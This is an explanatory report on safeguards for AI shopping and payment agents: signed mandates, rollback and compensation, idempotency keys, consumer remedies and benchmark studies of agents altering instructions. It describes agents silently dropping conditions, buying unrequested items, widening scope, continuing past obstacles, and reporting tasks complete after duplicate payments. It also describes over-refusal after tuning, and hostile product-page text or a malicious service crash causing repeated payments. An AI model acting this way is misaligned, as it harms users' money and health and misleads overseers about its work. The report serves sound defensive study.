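The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and Verifiable Intent are both early drafts. Verifiable Intent's specification is at version 0.1, and AP2 is at 0.2, a pre-release number according to The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*. Google and Mastercard contributed the drafts to the FIDO Alliance, which announced its plans for agent standards in April 2026. A payments working group with chairs from Mastercard and Visa is handling both, according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026). FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes the contributions as a foundation that the group will evaluate and develop further, so the final rules could differ.

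AP2's documentation is still inconsistent about the unit for price limits. It defines the limit in cents, but the example next to the definition shows a maximum of 100.50, which makes sense only in dollars. If one company writes a $50 limit as 5,000 and another reads that number as dollars, the agent can spend $5,000. The Citigroup trader's $444 billion order also began with a number entered in the wrong unit.

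EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for payment cards, has also released a draft framework for agent payments and asked for comments. The framework would let the companies involved in a card payment find out what the customer authorized, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). American Express had no live integrations of Intent Intelligence when it published the design in October. There is therefore no good evidence yet on how often mandates stop wrong orders in ordinary shopping, or how carefully people read the limits they sign.

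### Keeping the user's own words

Luitel proposes a broader system that would cover searches and other actions as well as payments. It has five requirements:

- A verifiable link between the user's account, the agent and the task
- Limits specific to that task
- A way to connect the records of every company involved
- A check before each action
- Records that reveal any later changes

For the shirt, the agent's provider would turn the request into limits such as "search for 15 minutes" and "no purchase", show them to the user for approval, and sign them. Each request the agent made would include a random reference number for the task. At checkout, the shop would look up the signed limits and refuse the order because they ruled out buying, even though the agent's login was valid. The number would also stop an agent from reusing permission from an earlier task. Because even a random number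 can help companies track someone, Luitel would keep it short-lived and show it only to those taking part.

The provider would also keep the user's original request, which AP2 doesn't require. AP2's records of the wheat loaf would show only that the user approved a list containing it. With the original request, an investigator could see that the user had written "gluten-free" and that the agent had weakened that requirement, which makes the agent's mistake much easier to prove. Keeping the request doesn't prevent the delivery, but a second model or a person could do so by comparing the request with the draft limits before the user signs them.

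Luitel credits AP2 with meeting some of the five requirements, but AP2 does not determine who bears a loss. Its developers want its records to help card networks decide that, and they leave the handling of disputes to others. They also don't specify how long each company must keep the records or how anyone would retrieve them. A signed mandate, like any other approval, could even weaken the user's claim over the wheat loaf.

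### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced S. 5051 on July 21, 2026, a bill that would give agents like these a legal framework in the United States. Its official purpose is to promote competition and make it easier for consumers to switch between online services (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). It would require large online platforms to let users act through another company's agent on the same terms as if they were using the platform themselves.

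In return, the agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), agents would then have to follow the user's instructions and expectations, avoid self-dealing and foreseeable harm, and keep auditable records in real time. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would have to identify or develop standards for verifying what a user has delegated, revoking that permission and auditing what the agent did.

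The duty to follow instructions and expectations could cover cases that a mandate misses. An agent that weakened a "gluten-free" requirement would arguably breach this duty, even if every signature was valid. But the bill doesn't allocate losses among the user, the shop, the platform and the agent's provider when an agent exceeds its authority, or settle when an agent's actions legally bind the user. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a request to "book a good hotel in New York" that leads to a much more expensive booking than the user expected.

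The bill also wouldn't expressly require the connected records that Luitel wants. NIST's existing work won't fill that gap soon. In a February 2026 draft, NIST proposed to start with agents that operate inside organizations and address agents that individuals use later, if at all.

In July the bill was before the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. If it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, Warner will have to introduce it again.

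## What can be undone after an order has gone through?

A signed mandate can help show that a user never agreed to a purchase, but it doesn't refund the money or return the goods. How an order can be undone depends on who controls the records it changed. A shop can correct its own database, while the user's agent can only ask the shop to do so.

### Rollback inside one system

Databases have offered rollback for decades. When a shop accepts an order, its database may have to reduce the stock count, record the payment and create the order. The database groups these changes into a transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none do. Before it changes a value, it logs the old one. If the third change fails, the database works backwards through the log and restores the old values, so the stock count doesn't fall for an order that doesn't exist. Once the whole transaction succeeds,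 the changes become permanent.

Software for running agents has a similar feature called a checkpoint, a saved copy of the agent's work that it can return to after a failure. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 systems with checkpoints. Some save the agent's conversation and its progress through the task, some save the files it is working on, and some save a whole virtual computer with its running programs. None of them can return the shop's records to an earlier state, so if the agent places an order at 9:05 and the user restores the copy from 9:00, the order is still on its way.

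Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *GoEX*, an early attempt to give agents a general way to undo actions. They argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than the plan for it, so an agent could act first and let the user reverse anything unwanted. For a database, GoEX could leave a transaction open until the user decided whether to keep the changes. For files, it used Git, which stores earlier versions.

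For outside services, GoEX needed a reversing call for each action, such as deleting a Slack message the agent had just sent. A developer could supply the call, or a language model could propose it. Patil and colleagues accepted that the model might get a new reversal wrong the first time, after which GoEX would record whether it had worked. That mistake is tolerable when the agent has sent a chat message, but not when it has bought a plane ticket. Where no reversal existed, GoEX limited what the agent could access. The paper reports no measurements of how well any of this worked.

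Undo is still rare in agent research. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. Undo is difficult partly because a tool has to prepare for a reversal before it acts. *CoAgent* (2026) describes tools that do this, for example by copying a database before deleting it, but it marks payments and external emails as unrecoverable.

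### Compensation across several companies

A trip may involve an airline, a hotel and a railway, which share no log. Each booking therefore needs its own compensating step, usually a cancellation. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, built an agent system around the saga design, which pairs steps in this way. If T1, T2 and T3 are bookings, C1 and C2 are the cancellations for the first two, and T3 fails, the system runs:

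T1 → T2 → T3 fails → C2 → C1

The cancellations run in reverse order because a later booking may depend on an earlier one. For example, if an airport transfer is linked to a flight, it is safer to cancel the transfer while the flight booking still exists.

Chang and Geng's example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne. The system books the outbound flight first, then a Berlin hotel, a train, a Cologne hotel and the flight home. If the flight home has sold out, it cancels the other four bookings. This assumes that the airline will cancel the outbound flight, perhaps for a fee.

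Suppose a user needs a non-refundable $450 flight and a hotel room that costs $20 to cancel, and has no use for one without the other. Suppose also that both look available, but each booking has a 10% chance of failing when the agent submits it. The chance that the first booking succeeds and the second fails is 90% × 10%, or 9%. When that happens, the user loses $450 if the agent booked the flight first, but only $20 if it booked the hotel first.

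| Sequence | If the second booking fails | Loss when that happens | Average loss per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fare, then hotel | The user has a ticket that the agent can't cancel | $450 | $40.50 |
| Hotel, then fare | The agent cancels the room | $20 | $1.80 |

The agent should therefore buy the fare last, after every other booking that could fail. Chang and Geng start with the flight because the hotel dates depend on which flights are available, but an agent can look up flights without buying one yet. If the fare disappears in the meantime, the user loses $20.

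This doesn't work as well with two non-refundable bookings, because one of them has to come first. If both are equally likely to fail, the agent should start with the cheaper one. It should also tell the user about the risk before buying either.

The evidence that agents can carry out compensation is thin. Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on four planning problems, including one about getting a family home for Thanksgiving dinner. The outputs were schedules, and nobody booked or cancelled anything.

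In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) simulated a task in which an agent had to book flights for three people. The third booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the other two. Their system, RAC, logs every tool call and uses ordinary code to run the cancellations in reverse order, although a language model may choose which cancellation matches which booking. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC cleaned up properly in two of three runs, SagaLLM in one and an ordinary agent in none. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, all three failed to clean up properly in every run.

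Three runs are far too few to rank these systems, and Perera and colleagues had to modify SagaLLM's code to get it working. Still, the results give no reason to trust any of the systems with a real group booking. RAC did better on simpler shop tasks, succeeding in all of them, compared with 90% for an ordinary agent. However, an agent also counted as succeeding on those tasks if it declined a task and left nothing behind.

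If RAC can't find a compensating step for a tool, it assumes that the tool has no lasting effects. This default is worrying for orders. Buying a non-refundable fare, for example, has no compensating step because its effect does last, so it would be safer to treat such a tool as irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi argue that even a cancel command doesn't by itself justify letting an agent act without approval.

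Users also need to know what a cancellation won't reverse. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a rollback screen that marks the effects software can't compensate for, so that users don't assume the undo button can undo everything.

Compensation also needs a trigger. A failed booking returns an error, which starts the cancellations. But if the agent altered the user's intent and ordered a wheat loaf, the order goes through without an error, and compensation can't start until someone notices that the bread is wrong.

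### Holding orders and cancellation windows

An order is much easier to withdraw before it goes out. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, describe an agent that reserves a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation email. Atomix lets the agent make the reservations immediately because it can cancel them, but holds the email and reports it to the agent as queued. If every reservation succeeds, Atomix sends the email. If one fails, it discards the email and cancels the other reservations in reverse order.

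In a test of irreversible messages, Atomix released all 500 valid ones and none of the 500 invalid ones. This works only if someone has correctly labelled the action as irreversible. Mohammadi and colleagues also gave an agent 30 shop tasks and made 30% of its tool calls go wrong. With Atomix, the agent finished 17 tasks without leaving unwanted changes behind, compared with 16 using a simpler method based on checkpoints. Holding back irreversible actions therefore seems more useful than the rest of Atomix's recovery system, at least compared with that method.

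*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds back every outside action until the end of the task. The agent edits a private copy of the user's files, and its messages wait in an outbox. Cordon then checks the whole task, which can reveal problems that no single step shows, such as a message based on a file that contained a secret key. In a test, it stopped all 45 tasks that broke a rule before any harm was done, compared with 14 for methods based on existing defences.

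An outbox is less practical for a trip, because the agent can't find out whether the hotel has a room until the booking leaves the outbox and the hotel answers.

A cancellation window solves this problem because the buyer can still withdraw after the seller has responded to the order. In the United States, airlines must either hold a fare for 24 hours without payment or let customers cancel within 24 hours without penalty, provided they book at least a week before departure. If the airline offers free cancellation, even a normally non-refundable fare can be undone for a day, so the agent can buy it earlier if it can finish the other bookings in time. The rule doesn't cover travel websites, so an agent that books through one has to check the site's terms.

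In practice, medicine orders can be undone for a shorter time, because an electronic cancellation can stop a prescription only if it reaches the pharmacy before the patient collects the medicine.

The agent's software can also give the user time to cancel by waiting before it places an order. If a user asks for oat milk at midnight, it could hold the order until breakfast and show it to the user then. The delay does little harm if the shop delivers in the afternoon. But if the order is for the last seat on a plane, someone else could buy the seat in the meantime, which could be worse than booking it by mistake.

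### When nobody knows whether the order went through

If the connection drops before the shop replies, an idempotency key makes it safe for the agent to try again. The shop stores the key with the result of the first attempt, so it can return that result without creating another order. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), software computes the key from four details:

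key = hash(agent, type of action, contents, time period)

The time period lets the user order the same milk again next week, but a retry just after the period ends gets a new key, so the shop won't recognize it as a repeat. The shop also recognizes each key for only a limited time. The design in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) recognizes a repeated key for 24 hours by default, so a later retry would count as a new request.

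A capable agent can avoid many duplicates without a key by checking whether the first attempt worked. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models on simulated services, including billing and email, in 25,930 runs. The table gives the results for the six leading models, which were told to perform each action exactly once.

| What went wrong | What the agent saw | Runs with a duplicate |
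|---|---|---|
| The service acted, but its reply got lost | A timeout, then a record of the action if it checked | 0.5% |
| The request was still on its way | A timeout, then no record if it checked too early | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | A normal success message | 74% |

Li proves that no amount of checking can fully solve the problem of delayed requests. Suppose that in one situation the request has vanished, and in another it will arrive in two hours. For those two hours, the agent sees the same timeout and empty record in both. An agent that always retries within an hour will complete the order in the first situation but place two orders in the second.

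Waiting before checking works if the delay has a short, known limit. When every delayed request arrived after 90 seconds, waiting two minutes gave the right result in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour gave the right result in only 84%, and the average run took 50 minutes.

Keys worked better. When Li let every service accept them, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%, and the models attached a key in 98% of runs. The remaining duplicates occurred when an agent left the key off its first attempt or created a new one for the retry. Software outside the model could prevent both mistakes by setting the key itself.

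The agents were also bad at noticing duplicates. In 90% of the runs where they caused one, they reported that the task was complete. The leading models caused fewer duplicates when a service gave them no way to check (13% of cases, compared with about 30% when they could), because they then asked a person in 87% of cases. When they could check, they trusted records that were sometimes out of date.

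A key prevents duplicates only if the service recognizes it. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models on 12 tasks where the service's reply got lost. Simple retries caused duplicates in 53% of trials, and adding keys reduced that only to 45%. Just three of the 12 services recognized the keys, and those three had no duplicates.

### How restoring an agent can repeat a purchase

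Checkpoints can cause duplicates too, because a restored agent may have no record of what it has already bought. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that pays Bob $500, using a reference number it made up. The agent then asks a service that Bob controls to confirm the receipt, and the service sends back a faulty reply that crashes the agent. The software restores the checkpoint from before the payment, so the agent pays again. This time it makes up a different reference number, so the bank treats the payment as new and Bob gets $1,000 in total.

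An ordinary program could resend the same saved number, but a language model writes the request again and may change it. Zheng and colleagues tested this with one model, Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank. The agent paid twice in all ten runs with a restored checkpoint and in none of the ten without. The test is small, but the explanation is convincing. The same thing could happen without an attacker if the agent crashed at the wrong moment.

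Restoring a checkpoint can also let the agent reuse an approval. In both of Zheng and colleagues' attempts, the agent used a single-use approval again because the service checked only that the approval was genuine. A service that kept a list of used approvals refused the second use. Shops that accept signed mandates would need a similar list.

Saving the checkpoint at a different moment doesn't solve the problem. Wu and colleagues built 96 tasks and caused a failure between the outside action and the record of it:

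- *Act first, then record*: recovery went wrong in 90 tasks, because the agent could repeat something it had already done.
- *Record first, then act*: recovery went wrong in 93 tasks, because the agent could skip something it had never done.

For the 30 payment tasks, the counts were 28 and 29. Wu and colleagues chose the worst moment for the failure, so these numbers don't measure how often agents pay twice in ordinary use. In a separate test of 1,735 runs on standard tasks, a restored agent lost track of an outside effect in only 2.3% of runs, but few of those tasks involved outside services.

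Zheng and colleagues propose ACRFence, which would log every irreversible call somewhere that restoring a checkpoint can't erase. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new call with the log. If the agent tried to pay Bob $500 again, ACRFence would return the earlier result without contacting the bank. If the recipient had changed, it would block the payment until someone explicitly approved a new course of action.

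This could stop duplicates even when the reference number changes, but the second model might mistake a new purchase for an old one. Zheng and colleagues had not built ACRFence when they published the design. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) has since presented a working repair of the same general kind and tested how five agent frameworks resume after an interruption.

### Refunds, withdrawal rights and card disputes

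If the seller refuses to cancel, the user may still have a legal right to reverse the purchase or be able to make a claim through their card company. The conditions differ between the main rules in the United States and those in the European Union.

| Remedy | Deadline | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Error rule in the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) | Promptly after learning of the error | An individual made the error while dealing with the seller's automated system, which gave no chance to prevent or correct it; the buyer must follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods and must not have benefited from them |
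| EU right of withdrawal | Usually 14 days after delivery, or after the contract for a service | A consumer bought online from a business, and no exception applies |
| US credit card dispute | 60 days after the card company sends the first statement with the charge | The cardholder didn't authorize the charge, or the seller didn't deliver the goods as agreed |

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a model law from 1999 that nearly every US state has adopted. Its error rule, in section 10, can help a buyer who types 20 instead of 2 on a website that offers no way to fix the mistake, but it fits poorly when the buyer's own agent makes the mistake. Most shops show a review page before payment, which probably counts as a chance to correct the error even if only the agent saw it.

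The rule also covers an error "made by the individual", but it is debatable whether that includes an error by the individual's software. Under section 14, automated systems can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. If the error rule doesn't apply, the buyer has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake and the terms of the contract.

The EU right of withdrawal is useful for agent errors because the consumer doesn't have to give a reason. If an agent orders the wrong jacket, the consumer can return it without having to show whether the agent misread the instruction or picked the wrong item number. The seller must refund the price and the standard delivery charge, though the consumer usually pays to send the jacket back. Since June 2026, EU rules have required online sellers to provide a withdrawal function on their websites.

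The exceptions include many orders that are hard to reverse, such as food that spoils quickly, custom-made goods, hotel rooms for specific dates, most passenger transport, and anything whose price depends on financial markets. The consumer would have to keep the wheat loaf and the plane ticket, but might be able to return unopened cartons of long-life oat milk.

Card disputes often depend on what "authorized" means. US law limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50, but a charge is unauthorized only if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit from it. If someone gives an agent a card to buy groceries, the agent's purchase is probably authorized even if it buys the wrong groceries.

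The rule for debit cards is stricter. If a consumer gives someone else the means to use their account, that person's transfers count as authorized until the consumer tells the bank to stop them. Lawmakers wrote these rules with people in mind, so how they apply to software isn't settled.

A cardholder can also dispute a charge if the goods weren't delivered as agreed, for example if the agent ordered gluten-free bread and the shop sent wheat. A dispute wouldn't work if the agent itself ordered the wheat bread, or for the twenty cartons of oat milk, because the shop sent exactly what was ordered.

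American Express's planned protection for eligible cardholders is meant to fill this gap, but it may exclude subjective requests. In the grocery order, a claim for the wheat loaf seems reasonable because "gluten-free" can be checked against the label. A complaint that the agent ignored "Keep it cheap" would be harder to win. If the cardholder approved a shopping list with the wheat loaf on it, they may need a copy of the original message to support their claim.

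## What changes when the agent alters the instruction?

The user's original message can support a claim after a purchase, and a checker can also use it before the order goes out to see whether the agent has altered the request.

An execution check compares the order with the agent's restatement of the instruction, and an intent check compares that restatement with the original instruction. The order for twenty cartons of oat milk fails the execution check. The order for the wheat loaf passes it because the agent restated the instruction as "the cheapest loaf, gluten-free if possible", so only an intent check can find the mistake.

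The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's guidelines for how its models should behave, similarly separates the risk that an assistant misunderstands a task from the risk that it understands the task but carries it out badly. In its example of a misunderstanding, a user asks for help cleaning up their desktop and loses all the files on it.

### What the restatement can't reveal

Suppose one user writes "a loaf, gluten-free, and keep it cheap" and another writes "the cheapest loaf, gluten-free if you can". The agent produces the same restatement, *r*, for both and places the same order, *o*, for a wheat loaf. A checker that receives only *r* and *o* has to give both orders the same verdict, however capable it is, because neither input shows that only the first user requires gluten-free bread. If it correctly approves the second user's order, it also wrongly approves the first user's.

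The same reasoning applies to an approval screen or a mandate that the agent drafts from *r*. The user may still notice the mistake because they know what they asked for, but no other part of the system can detect it.

A restatement can't simply repeat the instruction, because the agent has to add details such as the shop and the size of carton. A workable test is to compare the orders that each would allow. If A(*i*) is the set of orders that the instruction allows and A(*r*) is the set that the restatement allows, then the restatement is faithful when

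A(*r*) ⊆ A(*i*)

Every order that fits the restatement must also fit the instruction. Suppose the shop sells gluten-free loaves at $8 and $9 and a wheat loaf at $4. The first user's instruction allows the two gluten-free loaves. A restatement that names only the $8 loaf is acceptable because it is narrower. One that makes "gluten-free" a preference fails because it also allows the wheat loaf.

Working out A(*i*) is the hard part. Someone who asks for oat milk would reject a carton that expires tomorrow, but is unlikely to mention expiry dates in the request. An intent check therefore takes some judgment, while an execution check can often just compare item numbers and quantities.

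### Six ways to alter an instruction

An agent can alter an instruction in at least six ways:

- *Substitution*: the oat milk has sold out, so the agent changes its list to soy milk.
- *Changed quantity*: the user asks for two cartons, but the agent decides that the household needs six.
- *Dropped condition*: the agent treats "gluten-free" as optional.
- *Widened scope*: the user asks to move Friday's delivery to the afternoon, and the agent moves every future delivery.
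- *Unrequested action*: the user asks the agent to find a shirt, and it buys one.
- *Outdated instruction*: the user orders their usual wheat loaf on Monday and writes on Tuesday that they can no longer eat gluten. On Wednesday the agent sends Monday's list.

Hostile text that the agent reads, such as a command hidden in a product page, can cause any of them.

An outdated instruction is unusual because the agent restated it accurately at the time. In Help Net Security's *As AI agents start making purchases, security teams must rethink risk*, Donald Kossmann, chief technology officer of fintech company Chargebacks911, warns that an agent's permissions may stay valid long after the user's intent has changed. A standing weekly order is especially vulnerable because it is meant to save the user from repeating the instruction.

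### How the safeguards compare

The table below applies the safeguards from earlier sections to an execution error and the six alterations. The ratings are judgments based on how each safeguard works. They assume a $50 spending cap, a limit of six cartons, and a second checker that has the user's messages and the shop's product data.

| Fault | Fixed limits | Confirmation | Second checker | Mandate | Rollback or compensation |
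|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution error (two cases, not two cartons) | Catch it | Works if the user spots the pack size | Catches it | Catches it if the signed item is a single carton | Works until dispatch; unopened cartons may go back |
| Substitution (soy for oat) | Miss it | Works if the screen names the product | Catches it | Catches a swap made after signing, but not one in the draft | Unopened cartons may go back |
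| Changed quantity (six for two) | Miss it | The number is visible but easy to skip | Catches it | Passes it if the draft says six | Unopened cartons may go back |
| Dropped condition (wheat bread) | Miss it | Easy to overlook | Catches it from the ingredients | Passes it if the draft omits the condition | Rarely works for fresh food |
| Widened scope (all deliveries moved) | Miss it | Works if the screen lists every delivery affected | May take a vague request as permission | Doesn't cover changes that involve no payment | Someone has to restore each delivery |
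| Unrequested action (shirt bought) | Miss it if the shirt costs less than the cap | Works if the agent asks before paying | May take a vague request as permission | Blocks it where the shop requires a mandate for the task | The shop will often take the shirt back |
| Outdated instruction (Monday's loaf) | Miss it | Works if the agent asks on the day | Catches it if it has the latest message | Passes it until the mandate expires | Rarely works for fresh food |

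Fixed limits are good at catching the execution error because a wrong pack size changes the order tenfold. Most altered orders look normal, so checks on price and quantity don't detect the change.

### A shop that locks the order

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built τ-bench, a well-known set of tests and the predecessor of the τ²-bench tests described earlier. In its retail tasks, the agent works for an online shop and manages the orders of a customer played by a language model. The customer has a written instruction that the agent can't see, so the agent has to learn what the customer wants by talking to them.

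Under the shop's policy, the agent must list the details and get an explicit "yes" from the customer before it cancels or changes an order, or arranges a return or an exchange. The agent can change the items in a pending order only once. After that, the order locks and the agent can't cancel it either.

Suppose a customer's pending order contains a lamp and a backpack. They ask for a brighter lamp, and also want a larger backpack but haven't mentioned it yet. If the agent lists the new lamp, gets a "yes" and makes the change, it has followed the consent rule, but it acted on only half of the instruction and nobody can now swap the backpack. The agent should first have asked whether the customer wanted to change anything else, then made both swaps in a single call.

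To score a task, software compares the shop's database at the end of the conversation with the final state the task's author specified. This amounts to comparing *o* with *i*, and it catches a wrong lamp, a missing backpack or an unwanted cancellation even if the agent sounded confident. A real shop can't make this comparison as neatly because no one has written down the correct result.

The score doesn't detect missing consent. An agent that makes the right swap without waiting for the customer's "yes" breaks the shop's main safety rule, but it can still pass because the database ends up as it should be. The score also doesn't show whether a failed agent misunderstood the customer or understood them and entered the wrong item number.

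Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, compared the number of database changes and lookups each agent made with the numbers in a correct solution. In retail tasks, each extra mismatch in the number of changes cut the odds of success by 55% to 92%, depending on the model, while a mismatch in the number of lookups cut them by only 1% to 9%. This difference is partly a result of the scoring, since a lookup leaves the database unchanged, but it supports putting the closest checks on calls that change the database.

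### What the scores show now

In 2024, GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the τ-bench tasks. AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail* (2026) lists 91.9%, for Claude Opus 4.6, as the top published retail score as of August 20, 2026. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Retail* lists the same score for the τ²-bench version.

That is close to the highest score the original tasks allow. Cuadron and colleagues found that errors in the retail tasks capped scores at around 92%. In one task, the official solution exchanged a product for the identical product, which the shop's policy forbids. They also judged 53 of the 115 retail instructions too vague. For example, a customer might ask to pay with "the credit card" when they have two on file, but the scoring accepts only one. An agent can lose marks on such a task without altering anything, because the instruction left out a detail that the agent couldn't work out from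 what it knew.

Sierra, the company that maintains the tests, has since corrected many of the tasks. Its *𝜏³-Bench* puts text agents that reason before answering at about 85%, though that figure isn't for retail alone. Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 79.5% on a cleaned-up set of the airline tasks.

An agent with a high average score can still be unreliable, so Yao and colleagues also measured pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent completes in all of *k* attempts. GPT-4o's pass^8 in retail was below 25%. An agent with an independent 91.9% chance of success on each attempt would succeed eight times in a row about 51% of the time (0.919⁸). The true figure for a leading model is probably higher, because failures tend to occur on the same few tasks, but a shop that handles thousands of exchanges a day would still see many mistakes.

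Cuadron and colleagues also tested a remedy called SABER. Before the agent changes the database, a second model describes the proposed tool call in a plain sentence and asks the customer to confirm it, so the customer can compare the actual call with what they want. SABER also reminds the agent of the shop's rules and clears out old parts of the conversation. On corrected versions of the retail tasks, SABER helped the weakest of the three models much more than the other two.

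| Model | Without SABER | With SABER |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 66.9% | 77.7% |
| GPT-5 | 81.4% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.3% | 81.0% |

When Cuadron and colleagues tested the parts of SABER separately with the Qwen model, asking the customer to confirm raised the model's score to 80.5%, and reminding the agent of the rules raised it to 80.8%. The reminder worked just as well without taking any of the customer's time. The simulated customer also never tired of answering, so these results are a generous estimate of how much confirmation would help with real shoppers.

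### Requests that the agent can't carry out as given

An agent has the most reason to alter an instruction when it can't carry it out, as may have happened with the Davos sponsorship.

Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, tested this by rewriting τ²-bench retail tasks so that the right response was to stop. In some, the customer asked to exchange an item that wasn't in the order. In others, the order seemed to belong to someone else, which the agent found out only after looking it up. The researchers kept a workable version of each task to check that the agent didn't just refuse everything.

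GPT-5.5 stopped for the right reason in 27 of 64 blocked tasks in one run and 26 in another. To pass, the agent had to take a designated stop action and identify the actual obstacle, so some of the failures may have been harmless. Still, the results suggest a model that does well on ordinary orders can do much worse on those it should decline.

The agent may also notice the obstacle and continue anyway. In a parallel set of computer-terminal tasks, GPT-5.5 identified what was wrong in 54 of 64 cases but met the full standard for stopping in only 26. An agent could therefore write "the requested loaf is unavailable" and still order a different one. Developers could use software that detects such notes and holds the order.

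Chen and colleagues then adjusted the prompts and control software around the model. When they selected only for correct stopping, the score on the retail tasks used for tuning rose from 42% to 61%. On 32 new blocked tasks, the score stayed at 25%, and the agent completed only 9 of 32 workable tasks, down from 19. When they selected for both stopping and completion, the agent still completed 19 workable tasks, stopped correctly on 10 of the 32 blocked ones, and made no needless refusals. The samples are small, each result comes from a single run, and GPT-5.5 also played the customer and judged part of the results. Still, the results show why a shop should test both kinds of request, since tuning an agent to stop correctly may make it complete fewer valid orders.

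### When the shopper changes their mind

Most people don't give a complete instruction at the start. They look at what the agent found, then lower the budget or realize that an appliance won't fit on the counter. The instruction *i* keeps changing, and a restatement that was right five messages ago can become wrong.

*RealWorldShop* (Yang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models help shoppers whose requirements change, using a catalogue of 3.28 million real products. A language model played shoppers who revealed their needs gradually, revised them and rejected suggestions. Another model, GPT-5.5, scored each conversation from 0 to 2 on several skills. The seven general-purpose models averaged 1.37 for asking clarifying questions but only 0.67 for updating their work when a requirement changed. GPT-5 scored highest on updating, at 1.09, and reached a sound purchase decision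 in 71% of conversations.

Changes that affected several products at once were the hardest. The success rate fell to 48% when a shopper's change meant re-planning a whole bundle. A grocery equivalent would be a user who cuts the budget for the whole order after the agent has chosen the bread, so the agent has to reconsider the bread as well as whatever it picks next.

Forgetting what the shopper said seems to be a bigger problem than failing to ask. In conversations that the simulated shopper abandoned, agents scored 1.25 for their questions, compared with 1.43 in the rest. Their score for keeping track of what the shopper had already told them was 0.23, compared with 0.98.

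Yang and colleagues built an agent that keeps a separate record of the shopper's current requirements, rejected products and unfinished goals. When a requirement changes, the agent marks everything that depended on the old one as out of date. A final check blocks any recommendation that conflicts with the latest record. These controls raised Qwen3.5-27B's success rate from 55% to 71% without extra training. Training alone raised it to 65%, and training plus the controls raised it to 82%. When the record of requirements was removed from the agent with both, its success rate fell to 61%.

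That is good evidence for keeping an explicit record, though the shoppers were simulated and the conversations ended at a decision, before anyone placed an order. On a sample of 150 conversations, the model judges gave the same score as people in 88% to 97% of cases, depending on the skill. But the record is still the agent's restatement of the instruction, so if the agent writes down the new budget incorrectly, the final check will enforce the wrong number every time.

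### The case for useful deviation

An agent that stopped at every mismatch would annoy users. If one brand of oat milk has sold out, most people would rather get another brand than none. Some requests also contain obvious mistakes. If a user asks for a flight on "Friday, December 12, 2026", no booking can match both the day and the date, because that date is a Saturday.

If a user would accept 95 out of 100 substitutions, asking about every one means 95 unnecessary interruptions to prevent five mistakes, and the user will probably stop reading the questions long before the hundredth. This is a fair reason to let an agent choose between brands of milk, but a poor reason to let it choose bread for a user who can't eat wheat, because one of those five mistakes could make them ill.

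Under OpenAI's guidelines, the assistant should consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its literal wording, assume that users want what a reasonable person would want, and avoid trivial questions. If the user may have made a mistake, such as leaving out the word "not", the assistant should lean towards asking before it does anything costly. In explaining this approach, OpenAI says it expects agents to fill in details on their own while carefully controlling their effects on the outside world.

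The guidelines are much stricter once the user and the assistant have agreed on a task's scope. The assistant must stay within it, even when going further seems to be in the user's interest. If it can't finish the task within that scope, or could do much better with a broader one, it should tell the user and ask for approval.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks an assistant to book everything for a business trip to London. The assistant first lists its assumptions, including non-stop flights and a total budget of $4,000, and asks for corrections. In another, a user asks the assistant to delete old promotional emails, and it suggests archiving them instead so that the user can get them back. This suggestion departs from the request, probably for the better, but the assistant leaves the decision to the user.

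These rules come from the October 2025 version of the guidelines. OpenAI updated the guidelines in August 2026, but its *Model Release Notes* (2026) list no changes to the rules on scope. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 version that its models did not yet fully follow the guidelines.

Anthropic has a stricter rule for the classifier in Claude Code, which is to presume that the agent's own choices are unauthorized. The rule is meant for risky coding actions, and a shopping agent couldn't apply it to every choice of carton size, but it would suit choices that contradict something the user wrote.

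The best way to handle substitutions is to let the user decide in advance. If the grocery instruction includes "another brand of oat milk is fine, but don't swap the bread", an agent that changes the brand of milk is still following the instruction. Without such permission, swapping the milk may still be reasonable if the order is easy to cancel and the agent tells the user straight away. Before buying a non-refundable ticket for a different day, the agent should ask the user and wait for an answer, even though the seat may sell out in the meantime.

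Changing an order without telling the user is hard to justify. Telling them takes one sentence, and a user who isn't told can't correct the order in time or learn that the agent tends to make such changes.

### Keeping the instruction intact

The most basic remedy is to save the user's words in a log that the agent has no permission to change. The app that receives a message can copy it there before the agent reads it. Later messages go below earlier ones and never replace them, so a note about gluten sent on Tuesday appears after Monday's order. If the user writes "same as last week", the log also needs a copy of last week's order, because the message doesn't specify the items.

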